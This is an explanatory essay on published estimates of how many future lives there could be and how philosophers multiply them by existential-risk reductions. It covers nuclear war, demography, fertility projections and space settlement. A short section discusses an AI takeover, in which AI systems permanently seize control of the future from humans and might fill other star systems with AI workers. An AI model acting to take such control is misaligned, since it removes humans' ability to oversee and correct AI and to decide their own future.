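# Estimates of the number of future lives and their use in weighing existential risk from AI

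## Why do people multiply existential risk by the number of future lives?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Philosophers who compare ways of doing good often want to know how valuable it is to make such a catastrophe slightly less likely, compared with, say, preventing malaria. A common method is to multiply the change in the probability that humanity survives by the number of people who could still live if it does. That number is the future-lives multiplier, or N. Published figures for N range from under 30 billion to 10^58. Writers apply the method to asteroids and pandemics, and also to artificial intelligence, which might cause an existential catastrophe or help prevent one.

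### Nuclear war and the people who would never live

The idea developed in the 1980s, in arguments about nuclear weapons. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he believed the difference between the two wars is very much greater. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so extinction would prevent nearly all of human history from happening. The argument depends on the survivors, who would have numbered nearly 50 million in 1984, being able to carry on. If they had died out within a few generations, the two wars would have destroyed almost the same future.

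Parfit put no number on the lives at stake, and he expected support from people with different values. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret the happiness that extinction prevented. Others think the sum of happiness matters little and care about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, whose highest achievements are probably still to come. Only the utilitarian reason leads naturally to multiplying by the number of future lives, since doubling the number of future people does not obviously double the value of their art. Parfit himself resisted the principle that the greatest total is always best, because it implies that some enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. He named this implication the Repugnant Conclusion.

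The astronomer Carl Sagan had already done the sum that Parfit left out, in a 1983 article, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*. Sagan and his colleagues had calculated that smoke and dust from a large nuclear war could darken and chill the planet, perhaps enough to cause human extinction. Some commentators replied that killing everyone would raise the death toll only tenfold from several hundred million. Sagan answered that this leaves out everyone in the generations that would never follow. He assumed a static population, lives of about 100 years, and another ten million years of humanity, which he took to be typical for a successful species. That gives some 500 trillion people yet to come. He did not state the population, but the total implies five billion people per century. On these figures, the stakes of extinction are a million times those of a war that kills 500 million. Sagan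 also mentioned other measures of the loss, including culture, science and the significance of our ancestors' lives.

### The formula, and what it does with small probabilities

Sagan compared the sizes of two disasters. To compare two uses of money or effort, one also needs the probability that the effort makes a difference, and this gives the usual formula:

value gained = reduction in the probability of catastrophe × N × value per life

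If each life is given a value of 1, the result is a number of lives, which can be compared directly with the number a programme would save now.

The most quoted example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He took N to be 10^16 lives, supposing that a population of a billion could live on Earth for a billion years. He then considered lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10^-2, and a millionth of that is 10^-8, so the reduction is worth at least 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8, or 100 million, lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk should dominate whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole.

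Bostrom then considered a more extreme case. He took an estimate of 10^52 future lives, nearly all of them minds running on computers, and gave it only a 1 per cent chance of being right. He imagined reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20. The expected gain is 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives. Bostrom wrote that the reduction would be worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is only 10^20, so he understated his result by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't affect his argument, because either figure is far larger than any benefit one could provide to people now alive.

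In more practical comparisons, the size of N can decide which option is better. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defended the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. They compared a search for the remaining large asteroids that might hit Earth with their benchmark for doing good now, insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. On their assumptions, $100 spent on the search adds 300,000 future lives if N is 10^24, and 0.3 if N is 10^18, but only 0.00003 if N is 10^14. Bednets do more good only at the lowest of these figures. The two options are equally good when N is about 9 × 10^16.

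For work on AI safety, they acknowledged that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They assumed a 0.1 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert one in a hundred of those catastrophes. Each $100 then lowers the probability by 10^-12. At N = 10^14, that saves an expected 100 lives, and the break-even N drops to 25 billion. An N of 10^14 is much too small to justify the asteroid search over bednets but easily large enough to justify the AI spending. This difference comes entirely from the probabilities, which are guesses in the AI case.

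### What one accepts by multiplying

Anyone who uses the formula this way assumes that the reduction in risk applies to the whole future. In Bostrom's example, avoiding one catastrophe secures all 10^16 lives. But if another catastrophe is likely to follow a few centuries later, avoiding the first would probably secure only the lives lived in between. The philosopher David Thorstad begins *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* with the 10^-8 passage and argues that such estimates are inflated.

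The formula also gives each life the same positive value. Bostrom explicitly assumed that a life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. If the average future life were worse than no life at all, the same multiplication would count survival as an enormous loss.

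Much of the dispute is about whether to count people who do not yet exist. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so each additional good life adds value. Someone who accepts this view can use all of N in the formula. On a person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who exist or will exist whatever we do. Extinction would then be terrible because some eight billion living people would die, but the trillions who would never exist add nothing to the loss.

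Finally, the method weights outcomes in proportion to their probability, however small. A one-in-a-hundred-million chance of securing 10^16 lives counts as much as the certainty of saving 100 million. Many people would choose the certainty, and it is not clear that they would be wrong. Bostrom noted in passing that how to treat extremely small chances is an unresolved problem for theories that add up value. Greaves and MacAskill argued that their case holds under changes to most of its assumptions, but they allowed that it may depend on this treatment of small probabilities.

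### Possible lives, expected lives and life-years

Estimates of N can differ by many orders of magnitude because they measure different quantities. Some writers count the lives that *could* exist, supposing that people fill a place to its carrying capacity (the largest population it could sustain) for as long as it lasts. Others estimate the expected number of lives, which is the average of the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities.

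The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper gives an example of an expected number. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts a billion years, with ten billion lives in each century. A billion years is 10^7 centuries, so that future contains 10^17 lives. Multiplying by 0.001 gives 10^14, so the expected number of future lives is at least that large. The expected number can therefore be huge even when the most likely outcome is a short future, and a single unlikely scenario can supply nearly all of it.

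The formula needs the expected number of future lives. An estimate of how many people could exist is too high unless one multiplies it by the chance that people will fill the available space and time. Bostrom introduced his 10^16 as a potential number of lives, then treated it as a lower bound on the expected loss from a catastrophe. This is valid only if much larger futures, such as ones among the stars, are probable enough to make up for all the futures that fall short. Toby Newberry distinguished the potential number from the expected number in *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), where he set out to estimate the expected number and found no serious earlier attempt to do so.

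Bostrom gave some totals in life-years. A life-year is one year lived by one person, and 100 life-years are usually counted as one life, so his figure of 10^54 life-years equals 10^52 lives. A reader who mistakes life-years for lives will overestimate the number of lives by a factor of 100.

### Takeover and net risk

For most dangers, the catastrophe in question is extinction, and N is the number of lives lost. In an AI takeover, however, AI systems permanently take control of the future from humans, whether or not humans survive. Greaves and MacAskill pointed out that a takeover need not reduce the number of future beings, because the AI might settle other star systems and fill them with AI workers, whose lives might also matter morally. The harm of a takeover then depends on how good or bad those lives are compared with the lives that would otherwise have filled the future. Bostrom's definitions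 allow for this, since by "humanity" he meant intelligent life that originates on Earth, not the species *Homo sapiens*.

Developing AI may add existential risk, but it may also remove some, for example if it helps scientists stop an engineered pandemic. The probability in the formula should therefore be the net risk, which is the risk that developing AI adds minus the risk from other sources that it removes. If AI added five percentage points of existential risk and removed two, N would be multiplied by three percentage points.

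### The published figures

The lowest figure comes from the essay *Depopulation and longtermism*, which draws on *Long-term population projections* by Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024). The essay puts the number of future lives below 30 billion if the whole world reaches and keeps the present fertility rate of the United States. The highest figure comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose totals Newberry reports, and counts digital minds, which are conscious minds that run on computer hardware. Newberry's figure of 10^54 lives assumes that such minds settle the affectable universe, the part of the universe that something leaving Earth now could ever reach.

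| Figure | Unit | Source | Year | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 3 × 10^10 | lives | Spears and colleagues, as reported in *Depopulation and longtermism* | 2024 | projected, if world fertility stays low |
| 10^14 | lives | Greaves and MacAskill; Newberry | 2021 | expected, if humanity stays on Earth |
| 5 × 10^14 | lives | Sagan | 1983 | possible, over ten million years |
| 10^16 | lives | Bostrom | 2013 | possible, on Earth over a billion years |
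| 10^18 | lives | Greaves and MacAskill | 2021 | expected, low estimate |
| 10^24 | lives | Greaves and MacAskill | 2021 | expected, main estimate |
| 10^30 | lives | Newberry | 2021 | expected, all scenarios together |
| 10^34 | life-years (10^32 lives) | Bostrom | 2013 | possible, biological humans in space |
| 10^35 | lives | Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in Newberry | 2014 | possible, biological humans in space |
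| 10^54 | life-years (10^52 lives) | Bostrom | 2013 | possible, mainly digital minds |
| 10^54 | lives | Newberry | 2021 | digital minds, if they settle the affectable universe |
| 10^58 | lives | Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in Newberry | 2014 | possible, with digital minds |

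## How many people could still live if humanity stays on Earth?

If humanity stays on Earth, N depends on how many centuries people last and how many lives there are in each century. If people live for 100 years, the number of lives in a century equals the population, because everyone alive at the start has died and been replaced by the end. Life expectancy today is about 73 years, which would raise the count by roughly a third, too little to matter here.

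Newberry multiplied 11 billion people by a million years, or 10^4 centuries, and got 1.1 × 10^14 lives, which he rounded down to 100 trillion. Bostrom assumed one billion people for a billion years. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill assumed ten billion people for 500 million years. He illustrated this future with 954 stick figures, each standing for ten billion people, but showing all of it would have taken five million. Thorstad (2023) compared estimates of this kind in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

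| Estimate | People alive at once | Centuries | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newberry | 1.1 × 10^10 | 10^4 | 1.1 × 10^14 |
| Bostrom | 10^9 | 10^7 | 10^16 |
| MacAskill | 10^10 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^16 |

The estimates differ by a factor of about ten in population and a factor of a thousand in duration, so most of the disagreement is about how long humanity will survive.

### How long could people last?

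Because *Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated its natural extinction risk from how long it has survived. They assumed that natural causes such as asteroids, volcanoes and diseases carry a constant risk of extinction, μ, each year, so the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that our species is about 200,000 years old. If the natural risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be e^(−2.3), or one in ten. If it were 1 in 14,000, the chance would be one in a million. They concluded that the true risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Using the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, lowers the first bound to 1 in 870,000.

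These calculations show how surprising our survival would be at a given level of risk. Concluding that the risk is probably below some level also requires a view about which levels were plausible to begin with. Survivorship bias is a more serious worry. Only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can estimate its risk of extinction, so any species that does so may find a long record of survival, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors modelled this. If science can develop early by luck, then most species that develop it in a very dangerous world do so quickly and have a short record. Ours is long, which is evidence that our world is less dangerous. In their simplest model, correcting for survivorship loosens the bounds on risk by less than a factor of two. The inference fails only if science needs something like a fixed 190,000 years to appear. They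 found that implausible, partly because modern behaviour such as art appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before it became widespread in Europe.

Estimates based on other species are similar. The highest of the mammal estimates is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which implies that a typical species lasts about 560,000 years, and another estimate implies 2.5 million. For hominins, the group that includes our extinct relatives, the median is about 970,000 years after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Newberry settled on one million years. The bounds exclude nuclear war and AI because they cover only dangers that our ancestors also faced. Newberry still thought a million years conservative, because a civilisation that learned to protect itself could last hundreds of times longer.

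Bostrom and MacAskill assumed that humanity stays on Earth, and based their durations on how long the planet will remain habitable. As the Sun grows brighter, Earth will eventually become too hot for people, or the air will hold too little carbon dioxide for most trees and many food crops to grow. According to the estimates MacAskill surveyed in What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, heat would make the planet uninhabitable for humans in about 1.3 billion years. Estimates of the limit set by carbon dioxide rose from 100 million years to 500 million, and then to 800 million or more in a model that includes the weathering of rock. MacAskill chose 500 million years to be cautious.

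That is cautious about how long Earth will stay habitable, but not about whether people will survive that long. For an even chance of lasting 500 million years, the annual risk of extinction from all causes would have to stay below about 1 in 720 million. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in the last 541 million years, about one every 30 million years, and each presumably threatened any large mammals alive at the time. Using MacAskill's or Bostrom's duration therefore means assuming that people will learn to prevent or survive almost all natural catastrophes. They may well do so, since astronomers already track large asteroids, but Newberry's figure does not require that assumption.

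### How many people could the Earth hold?

Newberry assumed that the population would stay at the UN's projection for 2100, which was then about 11 billion. The UN (2024) now expects the population to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion in 2100, which is 700 million fewer than it expected a decade earlier. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a lower and earlier peak of nine billion in 2056, according to *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻. Using nine or ten billion instead of 11 hardly changes Newberry's result.

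Newberry thought 11 billion a safe lower bound. He noted that published estimates of the Earth's carrying capacity go as low as two billion, but almost all are above four billion, and some reach hundreds or thousands of billions. Goff, in *Theoretical Limits to Growth*, collected estimates that span more than seven orders of magnitude. The lowest, 3.1 billion, is an estimate of how many people could live at the average income of about 2016 without using up forests and farmland faster than they regenerate, assuming no better technology. The world's population is already more than two and a half times that. At the other extreme, the physicist John Fremlin estimated in 1964 that the Earth could hold 60 quadrillion people, or about 120 per square metre of its surface, before their body heat became impossible to get rid of.

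Estimates based on food fall between these. One team found that using all suitable land as productively as possible could feed 282 billion people. Sparing the tropical and northern forests cuts that to 150 billion, and giving each person 1,500 square metres for housing and other uses cuts the original figure to 54 billion. Each result depends on which limit the researcher considered and how they assumed people would live. In 1679, the microscopist Antoni van Leeuwenhoek more simply assumed that all the world's land was as crowded as Holland and got 13.4 billion. MacAskill did much the same with the present-day Netherlands and got about 70 billion.

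If Fremlin's crowd lasted for Bostrom's billion years, there would be 6 × 10^23 future lives on Earth alone. Nobody proposes this as a forecast, but it shows how little a carrying capacity constrains N. Carrying capacity is the number of people Earth could support, and populations no longer grow to reach it. Thorstad describes how, for most of history, populations grew until food ran short, so an estimate of the food supply was also a fair estimate of the population. Industrial economies could feed many more people than they contain, and the number of births now depends mostly on education, work, wealth and ideas about family size.

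### What demographers project instead

Demographers start from births. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023), a draft of the chapter later published as *Depopulation and longtermism*, explains why its answer is so far from MacAskill's five million stick figures. MacAskill asked how many people could live if humanity overcame every obstacle to keeping ten billion people alive, while Geruso and Spears asked how many babies would be born if birth rates that are already common became normal everywhere. They used a standard method that follows each group of people born in the same period as they age, have children and die. Their projection keeps to the UN's central projection until 2100, after which fertility in every country moves slowly towards the same long-run level.

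If that level is 1.66 children per woman, the rate in the United States in 2020, about 26 billion people are still to come. About 120 billion people have lived so far, so some 82 per cent of all human births would already have happened. At 1.8 the share is 77 per cent, or roughly 35 billion future births, though Thorstad gives about 30 billion. At South Korea's rate of about 1.0 there would be about 20 billion, so the choice among these rates matters very little.

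A rough calculation shows why. The world has about 135 million births a year, or about 3.7 billion in a generation of 27 years. To replace themselves, women need to have about 2.1 children each, because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can become mothers. At 1.66 children per woman, each generation is 1.66/2.1 = 0.79 times the size of the last. Future births then come to 3.7 + 2.9 + 2.3 + 1.8 billion and so on. This is a geometric series. If the first term is B and each term is r times the one before, with r less than 1, its infinite sum is B/(1 − r). Here that is 3.7/0.21, or about 18 billion.

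| Children per woman | Size of each generation relative to the last | Sum of the series | Geruso and Spears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.57 | 9 billion | about 20 billion |
| 1.66 | 0.79 | 18 billion | 26 billion |
| 1.8 | 0.86 | 26 billion | about 35 billion |
| 2.0 | 0.95 | 78 billion | – |
| 2.09 | 0.995 | 780 billion | – |
| 2.1 | 1 | no limit | – |

The series gives lower totals than the projection because it applies the low fertility rate immediately. World fertility is still a little above two, and in the projection it falls gradually. If three more generations of 3.7 billion are born first, which takes us to about 2100, and each later generation is 0.79 times the size of the one before, the total is about 25 billion, close to the projection.

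The bottom rows matter most for N. While fertility stays below replacement, the total is finite, and for most rates it is small. At exactly 2.1 children per woman, each generation adds another 3.7 billion people, so the total grows for as long as humanity survives. Over a million years it reaches about 1.35 × 10^14, which matches Newberry's estimate, though the method is different. Whether the total is tens of billions or 100 trillion therefore depends on whether women in the distant future have, on average, slightly fewer than 2.1 children.

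### Could birth rates recover?

Geruso and Spears are sure of the arithmetic but not that fertility will stay low. Their main evidence that it will is that it has not recovered anywhere. Among countries with good records, there are 27 where women born since 1950 have at some point averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lifetimes, and in none has that average risen above two again. In a later review, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) concluded that persistently low fertility is likely. They stressed the difference between lifetime averages and the birth rate of a single year. Payments and other policies to encourage births can raise the yearly rate a good deal, partly because some parents have children sooner, without much changing how many they have in the end. According to the Chinese report on their work, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick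 found fertility still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of levelling off in any.

No obvious force would bring average fertility back to two children per woman. A couple can decide to have two children, but no one chooses the average for a population, and in every country where the rate fell to two, it kept falling. Japan has been below replacement for 50 years. Still, the record of low fertility in modern conditions covers only a couple of generations, and the 27 countries are mostly rich and influence one another, so they are not 27 independent tests. This evidence is a strong guide to the next century but a much weaker one to the next ten thousand years.

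A common reply to the demographers is that some groups, often religious ones such as the Amish, have large families, and that their descendants will eventually make up most of the population. Simple arithmetic supports this. If women in a group of one million average three children and every child stays in the group, each generation is 1.43 times as large as the last, so the group passes eight billion in about 25 generations, or 700 years. In a published simulation that Geruso and Spears cite, such a group also took around seven centuries to have a major effect worldwide.

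But some children leave high-fertility groups, and at three children per woman, a group grows only if more than 70 per cent of them keep its habits. Studies find only a weak link between people's family size and their parents'. Geruso and Spears also point out that fertility is falling within the high-fertility groups themselves. In India, it is falling in each of 16 groups defined by religion, region and education. In low-fertility populations, differences between groups have raised the overall rate by only about 4 per cent, which would turn 1.66 children per woman into 1.73. These are good reasons not to expect high-fertility groups to reverse population decline in the next few centuries, but weaker reasons to think that no group ever will, and over a million years one would be enough.

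Others hope that technology will raise birth rates. People might want larger families if machines did the housework and looked after children, or if artificial wombs replaced pregnancy. Thorstad replies that birth rates fell even as washing machines, disposable nappies and fertility treatment arrived and working hours in many countries nearly halved. In a forum discussion titled *How do longtermists respond to With a Whimper*, one commenter doubted that a free button that produced a baby would tempt most of the childless people they knew. That is only an impression, but the case for technology depends on whether people have few children because children are hard work or because they want few. Geruso and Spears accept that robotic wombs and nannies might one day raise birth rates. They argue only that nobody should be confident of getting them within 300 years, before the number of scientists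 and engineers has shrunk too far.

### What if recovery is unlikely but possible?

Demographers have a good record over a few decades. The UN's 1990 projection of 8.5 billion people for 2025 was off by less than 4 per cent, partly because most of the people who would be alive in 2025, or their parents, had already been born. Projections for later centuries don't have this advantage. In 2004 the UN projected that the population would settle at about nine billion in the long run. In 2014 a leading group of forecasters thought the population was unlikely to peak this century, but the UN now expects a peak in the 2080s. The statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková estimate a 90 per cent chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2300.

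Even a small chance that fertility recovers can greatly raise the expected number of future lives. Spears and colleagues calculated where the population would settle if fertility returned to replacement level. It would settle at about eight billion if the recovery began in 2125, and at between two and four billion if it began in 2175. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of only 26 billion more births and a 10 per cent chance that the population on Earth stays at three billion for a million years. The second future contains 3 × 10^13 lives, so it adds 3 × 10^12 to the expected number, while the first adds only 2 × 10^10. The total is over 100 times the demographers' projection of 26 billion, though some 35 times smaller than Newberry's estimate. It would fall to 10^11 only if the chance of a lasting recovery were about a quarter of one per cent.

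The result could be too high, because a recovery by 2300 might not last a million years, or too low, because the calculation ignores any recovery that starts after 2300. A later recovery would start from fewer people, but according to MacAskill's notes, even a world with only a tenth of today's population would contain nearly 8 × 10^12 lives if it survived for a million years.

Geruso and Spears would object that a small population may not get the chance to recover. At 1.66 children per woman, births would fall below ten million a year by 2445, a level last seen around 800 BCE. An economy of that size might have fewer researchers and less specialisation, and might find it harder to pay for large projects, including those that protect against disasters. The demographers Marois and Lutz (2026) take a more optimistic view of the economics in *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the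 economy*. The fossil record is also somewhat reassuring, since our species survived for most of its 200,000 years with a far smaller population than this, though nuclear weapons did not exist then.

The value of preventing a catastrophe short of extinction also depends on whether the population grows back afterwards. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) examined three standard economic models of fertility. In the oldest, the Malthusian model, natural resources cap the population, so survivors of a disaster have more land each, grow richer and have more children until the population reaches the cap again. In the second, social norms fix family size, so a disaster that kills half of humanity permanently leaves the population half as large as it would otherwise have been. In the third, parents consider the income they give up by spending time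 on children. A disaster that spares machines and buildings makes workers scarce and raises wages, so parents give up more income and the population loss can grow. In one calibration, a disaster that killed 35 per cent of people eventually lowered the population by more than 80 per cent, though Alexandrie and Eden present this only to show that such an outcome is possible.

If norms set family size, Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars is reversed. The population never recovers from the war that kills 99 per cent of people, so that war also prevents 99 per cent of future lives, and killing the last 1 per cent of people prevents only the remaining 1 per cent. His conclusion holds only if the population recovers, which clearly happens in only one of the three models, the Malthusian one.

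Most economists think the Malthusian model no longer describes modern societies, where births have fallen as incomes have risen. Alexandrie and Eden mention that AI could make it relevant again. If machines supplied most labour and kept multiplying, the economy might grow until it ran out of energy or land, and natural resources would again set the limit. The Earth's carrying capacity would then be a fair guide to its population again, but the machines would be competing with people for the same land and energy. In the third model, AI that made people richer while lowering the wages they give up to raise children would tend to increase births, and AI that raised wages could reduce them.

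## How many could live if people settle space?

If people settle space, N also depends on how many stars they reach, and population and duration are much less limited than on Earth. Published estimates for biological people range from about 10^27 lives in the Solar System to 10^46 across all the galaxies people might reach. Digital minds could each need far less energy, which would raise all of these estimates.

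### The Solar System

Newberry took energy as the limit on population. The Sun gives off about two billion times the power that falls on the Earth, so if the Earth's share supports 11 billion people, the whole output could support about 2 × 10^19. Most of them would live in habitats in open space, which Newberry thought better than planets because there is no weather and no strong gravity to lift materials against.

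He assumed a duration of at least one million years, as on Earth, and at most five billion, which is how long the Sun will keep burning steadily. He treated every duration in between as equally likely, so the average is about 2.5 billion years, or 2.5 × 10^7 centuries. At 2 × 10^19 lives per century, the total is 5 × 10^26 lives, which he rounded to 10^27.

The available energy would allow each person about 20 million watts, roughly ten thousand times what people use now. Building materials might run out sooner. Mercury, Venus and Mars together weigh about 5.8 × 10^24 kilograms, or 290 tonnes for each of the 2 × 10^19 people, which would have to supply each person's share of hull, air, soil and radiation shielding. Even if the true capacity were a thousandth of Newberry's estimate, the total would still be billions of times his figure for the Earth.

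A bigger doubt is whether people would ever fill the space. Newberry assumed that they settle the Solar System up to its carrying capacity, and wrote that he had assumed the same for the Earth, although his figure of 11 billion for the Earth was the UN's projection. The population would grow from 11 billion to 2 × 10^19 in only about 60 generations, or 1,600 years, if women averaged three children and all the children survived. If they averaged 2.1, it would never get there. If people spread through the Solar System but only replaced themselves, humanity would last longer but the number of lives per century would stay the same, so N would be 1.1 × 10^10 × 2.5 × 10^7, or about 3 × 10^17. Reaching 10^27 would require a long period of large families, or some other way of making people.

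### The Milky Way and a missing factor of 100,000

Newberry said to estimate the Milky Way's capacity by multiplying the Solar System's, 2 × 10^19 lives per century, by the number of stars in the galaxy, which is at least 10^11. That gives 2 × 10^30 lives per century, but he printed 10^25.

This looks like a slip. In his summary table, the capacities for digital minds are 10^4 times the biological ones on Earth and in the Solar System, but 10^9 times in the Milky Way and beyond. Multiplying both by the same number of stars can't change the ratio between them. The higher figure also agrees with the Milky Way's total light output, which the philosopher Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, put at 4 × 10^37 watts, or 10^11 times the Sun's.

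Newberry's text and table also give different durations. In the text, a civilisation in the Milky Way could last until stars stop forming in about ten trillion years, which makes the average about five trillion. He halved this to 2.5 trillion years, or 2.5 × 10^10 centuries, to account for the chance that the vacuum of space collapses, a hypothetical event that would destroy everything. That gives about 10^35 lives. The table has 10^11 centuries and 10^36 lives. Greaves and MacAskill repeated the 10^36 figure in *The case for strong longtermism*.

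He assumed that people would reach between 80 galaxies, the number in our Local Group, and all 20 billion in the affectable universe. If every number in that range is equally likely, the average is about ten billion, but he wrote four billion, and later used eight billion for digital minds. He also said the duration was the same as for the Milky Way, then gave it as 50 trillion years, while the table lists one trillion.

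| Scenario | Centuries, in Newberry's text | Centuries, in his table | Lives, in his table | Lives, recalculated from starlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar System | 2.5 × 10^7 | 10^8 | 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Milky Way | 2.5 × 10^10 | 10^11 | 10^36 | 1.5 × 10^38 |
| Affectable universe | 5 × 10^11 | 10^10 | 10^45 | 3 × 10^48, if people reach every star |

Correcting only the capacity would give the Milky Way 2 × 10^30 × 2.5 × 10^10 = 5 × 10^40 lives. That is too many, because the galaxy cannot keep its present brightness for 2.5 trillion years. According to Ord, stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into starlight over their lifetimes, and the average star has half the Sun's mass. Such a star gives off at most about 9 × 10^43 joules. On Newberry's assumptions, a person uses 20 million watts for a century, or 6 × 10^16 joules, so each star can support at most about 1.5 × 10^27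 lives, however slowly it burns. The total for 10^11 stars is 1.5 × 10^38 lives. At its present brightness, the Milky Way would give off all this light in about seven billion years.

The printed 10^36 is therefore about 150 times too low for a civilisation that runs on starlight. It could be an even larger underestimate if people found better sources of energy. Ord mentions that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, more than fifty times the share a star releases.

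### How many people per star?

Bostrom published three estimates for biological people, all meant to be cautious. In 2003 he assumed that ten billion people could live around an average star. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars, so it could hold 10^23 people at any one time. In 2013 he assumed that only one star in a thousand has a habitable planet, with room for a billion people for a billion years. In 2014 he raised the share to one star in ten, counting planets that people could make habitable.

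| Estimate | Average people per star | Stars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | 10^10 | 10^13 | 10^23 people at one time |
| Bostrom, 2013 | 10^6 | about 10^19 | 10^34 life-years, or 10^32 lives |
| Bostrom, 2014 | 10^8 | about 10^20 | 10^35 lives |
| Newberry, Milky Way as printed | 10^14 | 10^11 | 10^36 lives |
| Newberry, Milky Way by his stated method | 2 × 10^19 | 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^38 lives, limited by starlight |

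Across the estimates, the number of people per star varies by a factor of more than 10^13, and the number of stars by a factor of 10^9. Bostrom's later figures are low because he assumed people would live on planets, which catch very little of their star's light. He thought large rotating habitats could raise the 2014 total to perhaps 10^43. So a future confined to one galaxy can contain more people than one spread over billions of galaxies, if people build habitats in the first and settle only Earth-like planets in the second.

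### Could anyone get there?

Newberry's evidence that people could reach other stars was that the two Voyager probes, launched in the 1970s, have already left the Solar System. That shows only that leaving is possible. At Voyager 1's speed, reaching the nearest star would take about 75,000 years.

The best case for going much further comes from *Eternity in six hours*, in which Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) looked for a way to settle every reachable galaxy without new physics. In their plan, machines mine Mercury and turn it into a swarm of mirrors around the Sun. Each batch of mirrors powers more mining, so the planet is used up in 31 years. The swarm's energy then drives magnetic guns that fire probes at distant galaxies. Each probe carries a rocket to slow it down and a 30-gram machine that can copy itself. On arrival, the machine builds more machines, which go on to the other stars in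 that galaxy. The version that uses the most energy needs about six hours of the swarm's output.

The number of reachable galaxies depends heavily on speed. Probes launched at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, those launched at 80 per cent 762 million, and those at 99 per cent 4.1 billion. According to Ord, if craft keep up a constant speed, the distance they can cover is proportional to that speed, so the volume they can reach is proportional to its cube. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach a thousandth of the volume that light can.

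Armstrong and Sandberg made two general assumptions: that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that they can automate any task. They estimated the machine's 30-gram mass by analogy with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and can build a tree. They acknowledged that it is much easier to show that a machine is compatible with known physics than to say whether anyone could build it. Some of the numbers are also very sensitive to the assumptions. A probe that uses a fission rocket to stop a 30-gram machine from half the speed of light would weigh about 31 tonnes, because the rocket must also slow the fuel it has not yet burned. With half the exhaust speed, the probe would weigh some 30 million tonnes.

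Launching 500-tonne machines instead of 30-gram ones would take between 750 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output, which is little on a cosmic timescale. The problem for biological people is the length of the journey. Even the nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, and most are billions. Armstrong and Sandberg considered a ship carrying human couples but thought it impractical because it would weigh thousands of tonnes and have "a whole host of social problems". Ord also thought such journeys would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans.

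If biological people ever live in other galaxies, machines will probably have to travel first, build the habitats and raise the people there from stored genetic information. Machines that could do this unsupervised, millions of years from home, would be very advanced AI, and they could just as easily fill the galaxy with digital minds, which need no air or soil. The estimates for biological people beyond the Milky Way therefore assume a civilisation that can make digital minds but mostly chooses not to. The Solar System estimate doesn't need this assumption, and the Milky Way is an intermediate case, because a slow ship could reach a nearby star in a few centuries or millennia.

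### Where the reachable universe ends

Even light can reach only some of the galaxies we see, because space is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. Cosmologists describe the size of space with a scale factor, a(t), which is 1 today and 2 when all distances between distant galaxies have doubled. Light travels a distance c dt in a short time dt, but measured in today's distances it gains only c dt/a(t), since the space it crosses has stretched. The total it can ever cover from now on is

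r = ∫ c dt / a(t), from today to the infinite future.

Ord expects distances to double about every 12 billion years in the long run. If they did so from today, light would gain 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next, then 2.2 billion, and so on. The total would never exceed about 17 billion, however long the light travels. Ord's full calculation, which allows for the matter that is still slowing the expansion, gives 16.5 billion light years. The sphere of that radius contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 per cent of those we can observe, and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. *A Map of the Universe*, an earlier study, separately estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass 2 × 10^21 stars.

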